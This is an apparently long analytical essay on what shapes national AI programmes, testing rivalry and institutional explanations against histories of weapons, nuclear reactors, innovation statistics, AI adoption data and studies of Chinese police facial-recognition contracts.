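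Ding replied to Drezner and colleagues that October, saying that the United States was well placed to win the competition over diffusion. He criticised American policymakers for focusing on keeping inventions from China, and warned them against turning away Chinese students who could add to America's supply of engineers. In December 2025 he was still arguing, in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), that using a technology matters more than inventing it.

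Ding based his verdict on skills and past adoption, so new adoption figures could overturn it without refuting the theory. The theory also covers only part of a programme's course, because it explains who gains from a technology that already exists. A government could accept the whole theory and still race to AGI because it fears what a rival might do with a short lead.

The Soviet Union succeeded at the technological frontier but failed at diffusion. It trained huge numbers of scientists, spent heavily on research and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. But its planned economy was slow to adopt computers. Ding told Schneider that the CIA had already noticed, in a 1969 report, how poorly new techniques spread from one Soviet enterprise to another.

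### Where new weapons came from

In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Evangelista asked whether the superpowers developed weapons in response to each other or for domestic reasons. His sources included declassified intelligence, the memoirs of weapons designers and Nikita Khrushchev's taped reminiscences. He concluded that American innovations began at the bottom, with researchers and military officers, while Soviet ones began at the top, with leaders responding to foreign developments.

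Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, in *Death Dust*, list the five stages that he identified in each country:

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technocratic initiative: scientists and officers propose a weapon | Stifled initiative: secrecy and central control discourage proposals from below |
| 2 | Consensus building: they win over colleagues and military services | Preparatory measures: limited research lays the groundwork |
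| 3 | Promotion: they take the idea to Congress and senior officials | High-level response: leaders decide to answer a foreign weapon |
| 4 | Open window: a crisis makes approval easier | Mobilisation: the state directs institutes and factories to the task |
| 5 | High-level endorsement: the government adopts the weapon | Mass production: factories make it in large numbers |

Evangelista's main case was tactical nuclear weapons, which armies meant to use on the battlefield. The notes to Evangelista (1989), in *Issue-area and foreign policy revisited*, document how slowly the idea gained support in the United States. In 1947–48 the US Army's staff college taught a course on atomic weapons whose syllabus included nothing about using them to support ground troops. Scientists and officers then argued for this use. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired a Defense Department panel on long-range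 objectives for atomic energy, and Major General James Gavin published an article on tactical uses of the bomb in November 1950. By then the Korean War had created an opportunity for advocates. The United States secretly deployed some systems in Britain and the Mediterranean in the spring of 1952, and in October 1953 the Eisenhower administration adopted a defence policy that relied heavily on nuclear weapons.

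Soviet leaders made their main effort after the American weapons appeared. In September 1954 the Soviet army exploded an atomic bomb during an exercise at Totskoye, in the southern Urals. American atomic artillery had arrived in Europe less than a year before, so some of the Soviet work must have begun before it arrived. Evangelista's stage of preparatory measures allows for this early work.

Foreign threats played different roles in American and Soviet weapons development. *Technological innovation and the arms race*, the dissertation behind the book, finds that American advocates first built strong support for a new weapon within the bureaucracy and then cited an external threat to justify it. In the Soviet Union, work on a new weapon began in response to a foreign one. Evangelista concluded in 1989 that domestic structure explains this difference well.

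He saw the American pattern again in missile defence. Physicists and weapons designers at government laboratories had promoted the idea before President Reagan did. Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, apparently as a decision from the top. A year earlier, a research report for investors had already described missile defence as a major national priority, with funding up 57% in a year and due to double in the next.

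Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, followed a similar course. According to Potter and colleagues, fear of a foreign radiological weapon was largely irrelevant to the American programme, even though senior British and American officers feared a German one during the Second World War and took precautions against it. They attribute Soviet research to concern about American interest in the weapons. Neither country deployed them.

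American leaders did sometimes start programmes themselves in response to Soviet advances. The United States created NASA and the agency now called DARPA in 1958 because of Sputnik, and President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test. Evangelista's scheme can explain the hydrogen bomb, since the physicist Edward Teller had promoted it for years and the Soviet test could count as a window of opportunity. But almost any foreign event could count as one, which makes the American half of the scheme hard to refute.

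If Evangelista is right, rivalry explains a follower's programme better than a leader's. American designers would still have had ideas for new weapons without the Soviet Union, though they would have lost their best argument for them, while Soviet leaders would have lost much of their reason to act if the United States had not been a rival. Transformer's account of how Silicon Valley persuaded Washington that it was in an AI race resembles Evangelista's American pattern. The Soviet pattern fits Chinese military modernisation after the 1991 Gulf War better than it fits Chinese AI, where private companies such as DeepSeek start many projects themselves.

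### Why some countries failed to build a bomb

Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), studied countries that had all decided to build nuclear weapons. This partly controls for motive, which makes it easier to see how institutions affected pace. He counted 17 dedicated projects. The seven that began before 1970, in the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India, all succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, only those of Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea had succeeded when Hymans wrote, and the outcome of Iran's was uncertain. The three successful projects took about 17 years on average, ranging from five years in South Africa to 29 in North Korea.

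Bomb projects should have become easier as knowledge spread. Most countries that started after 1970 already had experience with a research reactor, whereas nuclear energy was almost entirely new to the first three countries. Hymans blames management for the later projects' worse performance. He argues that projects go well when leaders give scientists ample resources, let them control their own work and win their emotional commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. In his view, leaders who interfere damage the professional spirit the project depends on.

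Whether leaders interfere depends partly on the type of state. Hymans places governments on a spectrum between two types taken from the sociologist Max Weber. In a legal-rational state, rules and established organisations restrain the ruler. In a neo-patrimonial state, officials depend on the ruler's personal favour and can't easily resist bad orders. Hibbs (2013), in *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, says that how leaders organise and manage their nuclear assets probably makes the difference between getting the bomb and failing badly.

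Mao's China is a hard case for Hymans's argument because it was largely neo-patrimonial yet tested a bomb nine years after deciding to build one. Hymans credits a faction led by President Liu Shaoqi, which wanted more orderly administration, and General Nie Rongzhen, who protected the scientists from political interference. The project advanced fastest when Liu's faction was strong. China's submarine-launched missile programme, which suffered more political interference, took far longer.

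McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) praised the book's argument about management in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, but two of the reviewers doubted that the type of state explains how programmes are managed. Matthew Fuhrmann noted that the Soviet Union was neo-patrimonial when it completed the second-fastest bomb project. The United States had the fastest, though it scored below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on Hymans's own index of government capacity. Fuhrmann thought the Second World War better explained American speed.

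Iraq was Hymans's main example of harmful interference. Gaurav Kampani replied that Saddam Hussein had mostly left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and that they had achieved little in that time. The chief scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, kept information in separate compartments and insisted on unproven equipment. Iraq also had weak industry and too few technicians. Yet it made progress with missiles and chemical weapons under the same ruler, so the type of state can't be the whole explanation. Hymans answered that institutions "are not destiny", and that exceptional managers or circumstances can offset them.

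External constraints are a serious rival explanation for the slowdown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the year Hymans uses to separate fast projects from slow ones, and supplier countries tightened their export rules during that decade. Many of the later projects were also in poorer countries. Hymans believes management explains at least as much as export controls do, but Fuhrmann objected that the case studies don't compare the two effects.

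The early successes also limit what institutions can explain. Truman's America, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China had little in common politically, yet all three built nuclear weapons within ten years of deciding to. Leaders who want one definite product badly enough can get it under very different institutions. This would apply to AGI only if AGI were a similarly definite goal.

### Different reactors from the same physics

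A power reactor's purpose constrains its design less than a bomb's does, since many designs can produce electricity. In most of them, a moderator slows the neutrons that split uranium atoms, and a coolant carries the heat away. Ordinary water can do both, but it absorbs so many neutrons that the fuel must be enriched to contain a larger share of the easily split isotope uranium-235. Graphite and heavy water absorb fewer neutrons, so reactors that use them can run on natural uranium.

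In the early 1950s the United States had large uranium enrichment plants left over from its bomb project, while Britain, Canada and France had little or no enrichment capacity.

| Country | Early power reactors | What favoured them | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Light water: ordinary water with enriched fuel | Enrichment plants and work on submarine reactors | Kept light water |
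| Britain | Magnox: graphite and carbon dioxide with natural uranium | Scarce enriched fuel and demand for plutonium for bombs | Built a second gas-cooled design, then one light-water station |
| Canada | CANDU: heavy water with natural uranium | Wartime heavy-water research and no enrichment plants | Kept CANDU for decades |
| France | Graphite and gas with natural uranium | Scarce enriched fuel and demand for plutonium | Switched to light water around 1970 |
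| Soviet Union | RBMK, with graphite and water, alongside the light-water VVER | Experience with plutonium reactors and too few factories able to make large pressure vessels | Favoured the VVER after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 |

The constraint explanation accounts for much of the original difference, and so does military rivalry. Governments in the same arms race had different military needs, so they supported different civil designs. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and Westinghouse adapted that technology for Shippingport, which became the first full-scale American nuclear power station in 1957. Britain designed the reactors at Calder Hall, which opened in 1956, to make plutonium as well as electricity.

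Light-water reactors later spread through most of the industry. American manufacturers offered plants at fixed prices in the 1960s, sometimes at a loss, and the US government supplied enriched fuel to foreign buyers. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that light water won largely because of its head start. The navy had funded early development, and each new plant gave manufacturers experience that made the next one more attractive. The industry might therefore have settled on a design that was not the best, since rivals can converge on a design because one of them moved early.

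Institutions affected when each country switched to light-water reactors. In *The Radiance of France* (1998), the historian Gabrielle Hecht describes how France's atomic energy commission defended the gas-graphite reactor as a national technology, while the state electricity company, EDF, came to prefer the light-water reactor. President de Gaulle supported the French design, and the government abandoned it within months of his departure in 1969. The centralised state that had protected this design then adopted a foreign one. From 1974, with a single national utility and strong central planning, France built dozens of standardised light-water reactors faster than most countries could.

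Britain kept to gas cooling for longer than its shortage of enriched uranium can explain. In 1965 it chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor, which uses enriched uranium, over American light-water designs. The shortage had eased by then, but Britain's Atomic Energy Authority had built its expertise around gas. The country's first commercial light-water station, Sizewell B, didn't open until 1995. Canada's continued use of CANDU reactors is easier to explain, because they worked well and the country mines its own uranium. Even so, in 2025 Ontario approved construction of a small light-water reactor at Darlington.

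France fits the prediction that differences caused by a shortage fade when it ends, while Britain fits the prediction that institutions preserve them. Chinese AI developers could follow either path if advanced chips became plentiful.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

The history of reactors and early bombs shows that rivals in an arms race don't always build the same machines, and that different institutions don't always lead to different products. But we can't use these studies to estimate probabilities for AI, because Ding studied only three industrial revolutions and Hymans only 17 bomb projects, and both knew the results before they developed their theories.

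AI also spreads differently from nuclear technology. A government that knows how to make a bomb still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can take years to produce, but anyone with suitable computers can copy an open-weight model in hours. Nuclear timelines are therefore a poor guide to how long a lagging country will take to match a model, though they may be a better guide to chip manufacturing, which needs scarce equipment and years of practical experience. Governments also ran the bomb projects from the start, whereas private companies build most frontier AI in the United States.

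None of these earlier technologies could do its own research, which is their most important difference from AI. Computers helped engineers design new computers, but people still chose the problems and did most of the thinking. Recursive self-improvement could therefore extend a leader's advantage in AI in a way that had no equivalent in steam, chemicals or nuclear weapons.

AI that can do engineering work would also weaken Ding's mechanism. He expects general-purpose technologies to spread slowly because people have to learn new skills and redesign their workplaces. AI already does a good deal of programming, the skill he thinks Japan lacked. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen asked whether AI might be unlike earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly and could drive its own diffusion. A country with few engineers could then catch up in adoption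 by using AI to install and adapt it. Factories, power lines and safety approvals would still take time. We can't infer how much from the lag of four or five decades that Ding found, because people did all the engineering in the cases he measured.

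## Comparisons across many countries

The United States and China differ in population, income, party system, capital markets, labour law and dozens of other ways. If the only evidence is that their AI programmes differ too, almost any of these differences could explain it. Researchers usually respond by comparing more countries, but the number they need rises quickly with the number of possible causes.

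In *National Innovation Rates* (2007), the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor counted some 20 to 30 major policies and institutions that case studies had linked to innovation. Suppose there are 30, that a country either has each one or lacks it, and that only one affects innovation. If the United States and China differ on all 30, comparing them rules out none of them. Each further country would rule out about half of the remaining candidates, so five more might be enough to identify it.

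But institutions often work in combination. In Taylor's example, strict antitrust enforcement seems to have helped American innovation alongside free trade and mobile capital, while weak enforcement seems to have helped Japan alongside industrial policy. Thirty institutions can combine in more than a billion ways, so the world's roughly 200 countries are too few to test every combination.

### Whether the type of capitalism predicts innovation

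Hall and Soskice linked liberal market economies to radical innovation using patents from just two countries. Taylor's *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation* (2004) tested the link across the industrialised democracies. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so an invention with many later citations was probably more radical. Taylor found that liberal market economies did not generally produce more radical inventions, and that the evidence for the theory depended heavily on the United States.

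One country can account for the whole difference between two groups of countries, as an invented example shows. Suppose later patents cite the average American patent 16 times and the average patent from anywhere else 10 times. If Americans hold 90% of the patents from liberal market economies, those economies average 15.4 citations per patent, while coordinated market economies average 10. Without the United States, both groups average 10.

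Britain, Canada and Australia are also liberal market economies, so the theory should apply to them, though a defender could object that leaving out the United States removes its clearest example. If they don't show the pattern, the cause may be something else about the United States, such as its size, military research or ability to attract foreign scientists. The history of AI is consistent with this. Canadian universities did much of the early work on deep learning, and DeepMind began in London, but American companies provided most of the money to turn such research into very large models.

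Dirk Akkermans, Carolina Castaldi and Bart Los extended Taylor's test in 2009 by using more measures of radicalness and comparing countries industry by industry. They agreed that the theory fails as a general rule, but found that it held in a substantial number of industries. It may therefore still help explain what kind of AI a country builds, even if it can't explain how inventive the country is overall.

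In the doctoral thesis *The political economy of technological innovation* (2006), Taylor concludes that no institution or set of institutions explains innovation rates consistently across countries and decades, but not that institutions have no effect. Taylor points instead to ties with the leading innovators, such as imports of machinery, foreign investment and educational exchanges. Countries with these ties tended to become more innovative almost regardless of their domestic institutions. In AI, the equivalents are advanced chips, American capital and training at American universities. This gives some support to the constraint explanation, because a foreign government can cut off all three.

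### External threat as a cause of innovation

Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation* (2016) proposes "creative insecurity" as a more basic cause of innovation than institutions. New technology costs money that a government could spend on other things, and it destroys jobs and sometimes whole industries. People who expect to lose from it try to block it, and they often succeed when a country's main conflicts are internal. When a foreign threat seems more serious, leaders can overcome this resistance, because the country needs better weapons or more exports to pay for essential imports. A threatened country then uses institutions as tools to innovate, and different countries can choose different ones.

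The theory could explain why Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and South Korea all became innovative quickly despite their different political and economic systems. *The Politics of Innovation* (2018), a summary of a talk by Taylor published by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes the Israeli case. In the late 1960s Israel created elite science and technology units in its armed forces. Private companies formed as the new technologies developed, often with government grants, and business leaders moved in and out of public service. By the 1990s Israel was one of the leading countries on NASDAQ, a US stock exchange.

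Statistical tests on many countries also find that states facing powerful, unfriendly neighbours or rivals tend to innovate more, including at the frontier of military technology. This is the strongest general evidence for the view that rivalry matters more than institutions. Military budgets alone don't explain the pattern, since Taylor notes that Switzerland is as innovative as countries that spend heavily on defence.

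Daniel Aum and Fei-Ling Wang tested the theory on China in 2022 by examining research spending and policy, which show a government's response to a threat more directly than patents do. According to Georgia Tech's *What Drives China's Innovation Efforts in the Science and Technology Fields?*, the results were mixed. China pushed harder for innovation when external threats outweighed internal ones, but also after external threats had eased. Aum and Wang therefore proposed a second motive, "creative ambition", the wish for more power and influence in the world. Their example is a Chinese programme from 2010 to support industries in which no foreign company was yet entrenched.

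The theory allows for two motives, so a Chinese push for technology fits it whether threats are rising or falling. Finland raises a similar difficulty. Taylor believes it may have held back from innovation during the Cold War to keep the peace, then pursued it afterwards to compete economically. If a threat can either encourage or discourage innovation, an analyst needs to say in advance which effect to expect.

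Perceived threats can also result from lobbying, as with the American weapons that Evangelista studied. In that case alarm and innovation would rise together, even though the alarm did not start the work.

Even if Taylor is right, creative insecurity explains how fast a country innovates, not what it builds. A threatened government might pay for drones, chip factories or better hospital software. The theory also doesn't require anyone to believe in AGI. It supports the claim that governments respond to rivals, which is much weaker than the claim that they are racing to AGI.

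### Two countries and 32 combinations

Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra, researchers at two Brazilian universities, tried to find out directly what puts a country at the AI frontier. Inkstick's *Why the US and China are Leading the AI Race* describes their 2026 paper, *Pathways to Technological Hegemony*, which uses qualitative comparative analysis. This method is meant for samples too small for ordinary statistics:

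1. The researcher picks an outcome and several conditions that might produce it.
2. Each country gets a score of 1 or 0 on each condition.
3. A truth table lists every possible combination of scores and shows which countries have it.
4. A condition is necessary if every country with the outcome has it. It is sufficient if every country that has it also has the outcome.

The three researchers scored the United States and China on regulatory policy, government investment, private-sector dynamism, military integration and dependence on foreign semiconductors. They concluded that government investment and military integration are the "most decisive factors" for leadership in AI. In their view, companies such as Google and OpenAI matter but would have limited impact without state resources and military uses.

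Five yes-or-no conditions make 32 possible combinations, and two countries can fill at most two of them, leaving at least 30 empty. Both countries are also at the frontier, so there are no failures to compare them with. Without failures, every condition that either country meets counts as sufficient, and every condition that both meet counts as necessary. Having nuclear weapons and holding a permanent seat on the UN Security Council would therefore each count as both necessary and sufficient, just as government investment does.

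Chance could produce a similar finding. If a coin toss decided every score, each condition would have a 25% chance of being present in both countries, and there would be a 37% chance that at least two of the five conditions were present in both.

The result is also sensitive to how the researchers scored each country. They scored the United States as dependent on foreign chips, because it relies on TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, and China as less dependent, because it has invested in its own producers. But Chinese developers also want foreign chips that they can't freely buy. If the researchers had scored both countries as dependent, dependence on foreign chips would have passed the same test as a necessary condition for leading in AI.

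The researchers recommend adding the European Union, Japan and India. This would add some failures, but even ten cases would leave at least 22 combinations without an example. A larger sample also wouldn't show whether rivalry or institutions better explain the course of national programmes. A government might spend heavily and involve its armed forces because it fears a rival, or because it has long supported industry in this way.

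### When competition changes institutions

Zhenyu Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, treats institutions as a result of competition. Wang starts from the sociologist Charles Tilly's theory that war built the modern European state, because rulers needed money to fight and officials to collect it. Wang thinks a similar effect now comes from competition over sovereign AI, a country's ability to develop AI with its own infrastructure, data, workers and companies. When leaders see the rivalry as serious, they strengthen the state's ability to raise resources, direct firms and agencies, provide services such as training and research networks, and gather information.

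Wang compared official statements and new institutions in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore since 2017. The United States, which named China a strategic competitor in 2017, saw the sharpest rivalry and did the most. It restricted exports of advanced chips and, in 2023 alone, issued nine orders, plans and acts on AI at ministerial level or higher. French leaders also worried about falling behind, and an official report in 2018 warned that the country could become a "data colony". But France had no specific opponent in mind, and its new bodies were more modest, including INESIA, an institute set up in 2025 to evaluate AI models. Brazil had no significant rival. It adopted its first comprehensive AI strategy in 2021 and didn't officially connect AI with national sovereignty until 2024.

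This ordering fits Wang's argument, but differences in wealth could produce a similar one, since the United States can outspend Brazil whatever the level of threat. All four countries strengthened their states, so the comparison includes no country whose leaders saw a serious rivalry and did little about it. Wang also relies on official documents as evidence of what leaders believed and of much of what they did, but a government announcing an expensive programme has a reason to call the competition urgent.

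Still, Wang's examples make it harder to treat rivalry and institutions as separate causes. American chip controls are now an institution, and they exist largely because of competition with China. Wang also finds that countries' aims and methods vary with their international position and resources, so competition doesn't make them all alike.

Dates can help to partly separate the effects of institutions from those of the race to AGI. China's *hukou* system and American venture capital are decades older than the current competition over AI, so the competition can't have created them. Their effects therefore test the institutional explanation better than those of an agency founded in 2023.

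### Four programmes outside the United States and China

France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India differ widely in income, form of government and the threats they face. If foreign threats mainly determine AI programmes, South Korea and India should have the most ambitious ones, because both border a nuclear-armed adversary.

| Country | Main aims | Funding | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
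| France | Leadership in Europe and a "third way" between the United States and China | €109 billion of investment announced in 2025, mostly from private and foreign investors | Mistral AI's models, many of them open-weight |
| South Korea | A place among the top three AI powers, with its own models | Government AI budget of about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for 2026 | Large models from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage |
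| UAE | An economy less dependent on oil, and a role as a global computing centre | State-controlled investment funds and foreign partners | The Falcon open-weight models and a very large computing campus in Abu Dhabi |
| India | Affordable AI for public services and many languages | 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years from 2024 | Subsidised access to about 38,000 chips, and Sarvam AI's models for Indian languages |

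France has a long tradition of state-led industry, and President Macron has been personally involved in its AI programme. Wang says Macron contacted Nvidia's leadership on Mistral's behalf when the company wanted a partnership. Macron also presented the €109 billion plan as France's answer to Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project. Yet Mistral is a venture-backed company whose founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, so it has more in common with an American laboratory than with France's state-run nuclear programme. French institutions seem to have had more effect on how the government helped than on what Mistral built.

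In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to compete to build national AI models. It offered them chips and data, and planned to eliminate some at each stage. The goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. In January 2026 the government dropped two teams, including one from Naver, the country's largest internet company. Earlier South Korean governments had run industrial policy in a similar way, giving companies cheap credit and expecting export results in return. The 95% target was a response to foreign competition, but a country with that target isn't trying to reach AGI first.

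The UAE has plenty of capital and energy but depends on American chips. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove equipment made by China's Huawei and to sell its Chinese investments. Rivalry between the United States and China therefore shaped the Emirati programme, even though the UAE was not competing with either for AGI. The UAE's need for scarce chips gave the supplier leverage over its programme, and the constraint explanation predicts that suppliers of scarce inputs will gain this kind of control.

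India has fought wars with both China and Pakistan, yet its programme is the smallest of the four relative to its population. South Korea's one-year AI budget is more than five times the five-year budget of India's main AI programme, although India has about 28 times as many people. The budgets cover different activities, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason, and India's low income is a more likely one. India's emphasis on public services also fits its government's record of building digital identity and payment systems for more than a billion people.

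The size of these programmes therefore doesn't follow the level of threat. But institutions don't fully explain the programmes' content either, since all four countries have supported their own general language models. They may have done so to avoid depending on American or Chinese companies. That motive is a response to competition between larger powers, but a country can satisfy it with a model that is a year behind. None of the four had caught up with the American and Chinese leaders by late 2026.

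Countries differ more clearly in how they apply AI. *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them* (Kerry and Mishra, 2026) maps private investment in AI companies from 2014 to 2025. Indian investment was concentrated in financial technology, education and wellness, while Japanese investment was concentrated in robotics, manufacturing and transport. France and Germany specialised in industrial automation, medical technology and legal software. The United States had substantial investment in nearly every field.

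We would expect this pattern if countries build AI for industries they already have, and an AGI race doesn't explain it. But it isn't direct evidence for institutions, because a country with many car factories has a market for factory AI regardless of how its banks and unions work. The category covering infrastructure, models, research and governance also took about 42% of the worldwide total, more than any other. The data leave out most direct government spending, which matters a great deal in the UAE and China.

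### How widely people use AI

A country can lead in building AI without leading in its use. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The UAE was first with 70.1%, while the United States was 21st with 31.3%. Chi-gyu Hwang reported for the South Korean outlet DigitalToday that use exceeded 30% in 26 economies, up from 18 a quarter earlier.

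CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* concludes that AI adoption is "fairly independent" of AI development. It attributes high use in the UAE and Singapore partly to their investment in fast internet connections and digital training. This fits Ding's argument that inventing a general-purpose technology and spreading it are different achievements.

National income is the simplest alternative to an institutional explanation. Anthropic, which develops Claude, compared use of the model across countries in 2025 and found that 1% more GDP per person went with 0.7% more use per person. Singapore is roughly 33 times as rich per person as India, so income alone would predict about 12 times as much use per person. Anthropic found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would suggest and India 0.27 times as much, which makes Singapore's use per person about 17 times India's. Income therefore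 accounts for most of this gap.

GDP per person predicts AI adoption much less well among countries that are closer in income. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that it still explained uneven adoption well. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) divided the countries in Anthropic's own data into three income groups and found that the relationship weakened in all of them and largely disappeared among the 38 middle-income countries. The Seychelles, an outlier, had also affected the estimate. It had far more recorded use than comparable countries, probably because people elsewhere were routing their internet traffic through it. Some weakening is expected, since income varies less within a group than across the whole world. But a government in a middle-income country can't assume that adoption will follow growth.

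The UAE is an even clearer exception. Its GDP per person is a little under 60% of America's. If Microsoft's measure followed the relationship that Anthropic found, about 21% of people in the UAE would use AI, which is less than a third of the actual share. Government policy is one plausible reason. Others are that the UAE is small and urban, and that most of its workers are immigrants.

Claude use is also high in countries with very different institutions and levels of threat, so neither foreign danger nor a single type of economy explains it. In 2025, the five countries with the most use relative to their working-age populations were Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. Israel and South Korea face serious military threats, while New Zealand is among the safest countries in the world.

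The measurements have gaps. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* starts with anonymised data from the company's own products, then adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. The result counts anyone who used a generative AI product in the period, so a person who tried a chatbot once counts the same as a programmer who works with one all day. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Anthropic's data can't be used for China, because the company doesn't offer Claude there.

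Comparisons of Chinese and American AI adoption are especially uncertain. CSIS cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. In a 2024 survey by SAS and Coleman Parkes, however, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. McKinsey found almost no difference in overall use between Greater China and North America in 2025, but regular use at work was higher in Greater China, at 25% compared with 15%. These figures can all be accurate, because a country's companies may adopt AI faster than its population does.

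## Natural experiments: police contracts in China and chip export controls

When comparing countries can't isolate one cause, researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which chance or a decision made elsewhere exposes some people or companies to a possible cause but not others. If the two groups were alike beforehand, the cause probably explains any later difference between them.

Two natural experiments bear on AI programmes. Chinese police forces buy facial-recognition software partly in response to local unrest, which depends to some extent on the weather. Since 2022 the US government has repeatedly changed which AI chips Chinese companies may buy. Researchers can use the police purchases to study the effect of an institution and the chip rules to study the effect of a constraint.

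Comparing companies within China also holds the international rivalry constant. These companies all have the same national government and the same American competitors, so the race can't easily explain why some pull ahead after winning a police contract.

### Unrest, weather and police contracts

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines three sets of records. The first is news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. The second is procurement records of 28,023 contracts between public security agencies, such as police forces, and companies that make facial-recognition AI. The third is the registrations that Chinese companies must file with a ministry for new software and major upgrades. The economists used these to count the products of 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and trained a neural network to sort the products by intended customer.

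They first asked whether unrest leads police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, police AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. But a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology. The researchers therefore used the weather as a source of chance variation:

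1. On a day when unrest breaks out somewhere in China, local weather affects whether it also breaks out in a given prefecture. Thunder was one of the strongest predictors.
2. The researchers used the weather on such days to predict each prefecture's unrest.
3. They then checked whether police bought more AI after quarters with high predicted unrest.

If weather of this kind adds two incidents in a prefecture and the police there sign one extra contract, each incident leads to half a contract, assuming the weather affects contracts only through unrest. Beraja and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the simple correlation. The estimate depends partly on how their software randomly divides the data, and the median across 100 divisions was 0.24, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When there was no unrest elsewhere, the weather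 did not predict purchases, so it probably wasn't prompting police to buy equipment for reasons other than unrest.

The software also seems to have helped the police curb unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of weather conducive to unrest by about a quarter. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect.

Beraja and colleagues then looked at the companies. They called a police contract politically motivated if the prefecture had seen above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had produced about 10 more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers. When the researchers used the weather to decide which contracts counted as politically motivated, the increase was about nine products, including four for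 commercial customers.

The weather influenced where unrest occurred but didn't determine which companies won contracts, so police could have chosen companies that were about to grow anyway. However, the companies' output was not growing unusually fast before they won the contracts. The researchers also compared them with companies that had won contracts from other public bodies in the same prefectures affected by unrest. The police contractors gained about 10 more products than these companies. Adjusting for company size and contract value reduced the difference to about four, and that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. When unrest was predicted from the weather, the adjusted estimate was again about four, but much more precise. The adjustment may be too strict, since the money from a contract is one of the ways it helps a company.

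Companies with politically motivated contracts were also about three times as likely to start exporting as those with contracts from other public bodies. But only about 1% of companies with politically motivated contracts sold AI abroad between 2014 and 2021, so this comparison is based on few cases.

Beraja and colleagues found that companies' commercial output rose at least as much after police contracts signed following unrest as after those signed in calmer times. This is evidence that demanding political customers didn't pull engineers away from commercial work. Companies without contracts didn't produce less either, even those headquartered in the same places as the winners. The data cover only facial recognition, so they can't show whether that industry drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI.

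### What police data added

A company can use police video to build products for other customers. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could handle at least 30 million faces. After training an algorithm to follow a face from one street camera to another, a company can adapt it to follow shoppers around a store.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, measured how much this access to data is worth. They called a police contract data-rich if the prefecture had an above-median number of high-resolution surveillance cameras per person when the police signed it, and data-scarce otherwise. Their method, called triple differences, makes three comparisons:

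- It compares each company's output before and after its first police contract.
- It removes changes that affected all the companies in the same half-year, such as a new national policy on AI.
- It compares the increase after data-rich contracts with the increase after data-scarce ones.

The table gives the estimated change in a company's total number of commercial products, relative to the half-year before its first contract.

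| Time | Data-scarce contract | Data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| One year after | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Two years after | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Three years after | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |

The estimated effect of the extra data is the difference after three years, about two commercial products (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9). The difference of 0.6 two years before the contract is small enough to be due to chance.

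Both groups had police contracts, so the benefits of any such contract, such as revenue and prestige, mostly cancel out. But companies with data-rich contracts had average capital of $35 million, compared with $20 million for the others, and had already produced more software. Adjusting for capital, age, earlier funding and earlier output barely changed the result. The result also held without contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections may be especially valuable.

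The extra data accounts for about a quarter of the 7.7 products. The remaining 5.8 could reflect other benefits of a police contract, or growth that the winning companies would have had anyway.

Police contracts thus changed incentives in both ways that the theory of directed technical change suggests. The orders enlarged the market for facial recognition, and the data made the next product cheaper to develop. Companies also produced about three more government products after data-rich contracts than after data-scarce ones, so they did not develop more commercial products by neglecting their work for the police.

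### State investors and foreign customers

The same group of economists later studied Chinese governments as investors. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces 1,863 government venture capital funds that had invested $912 billion in all sectors over about a decade. AI companies received 23% of this, or roughly $210 billion.

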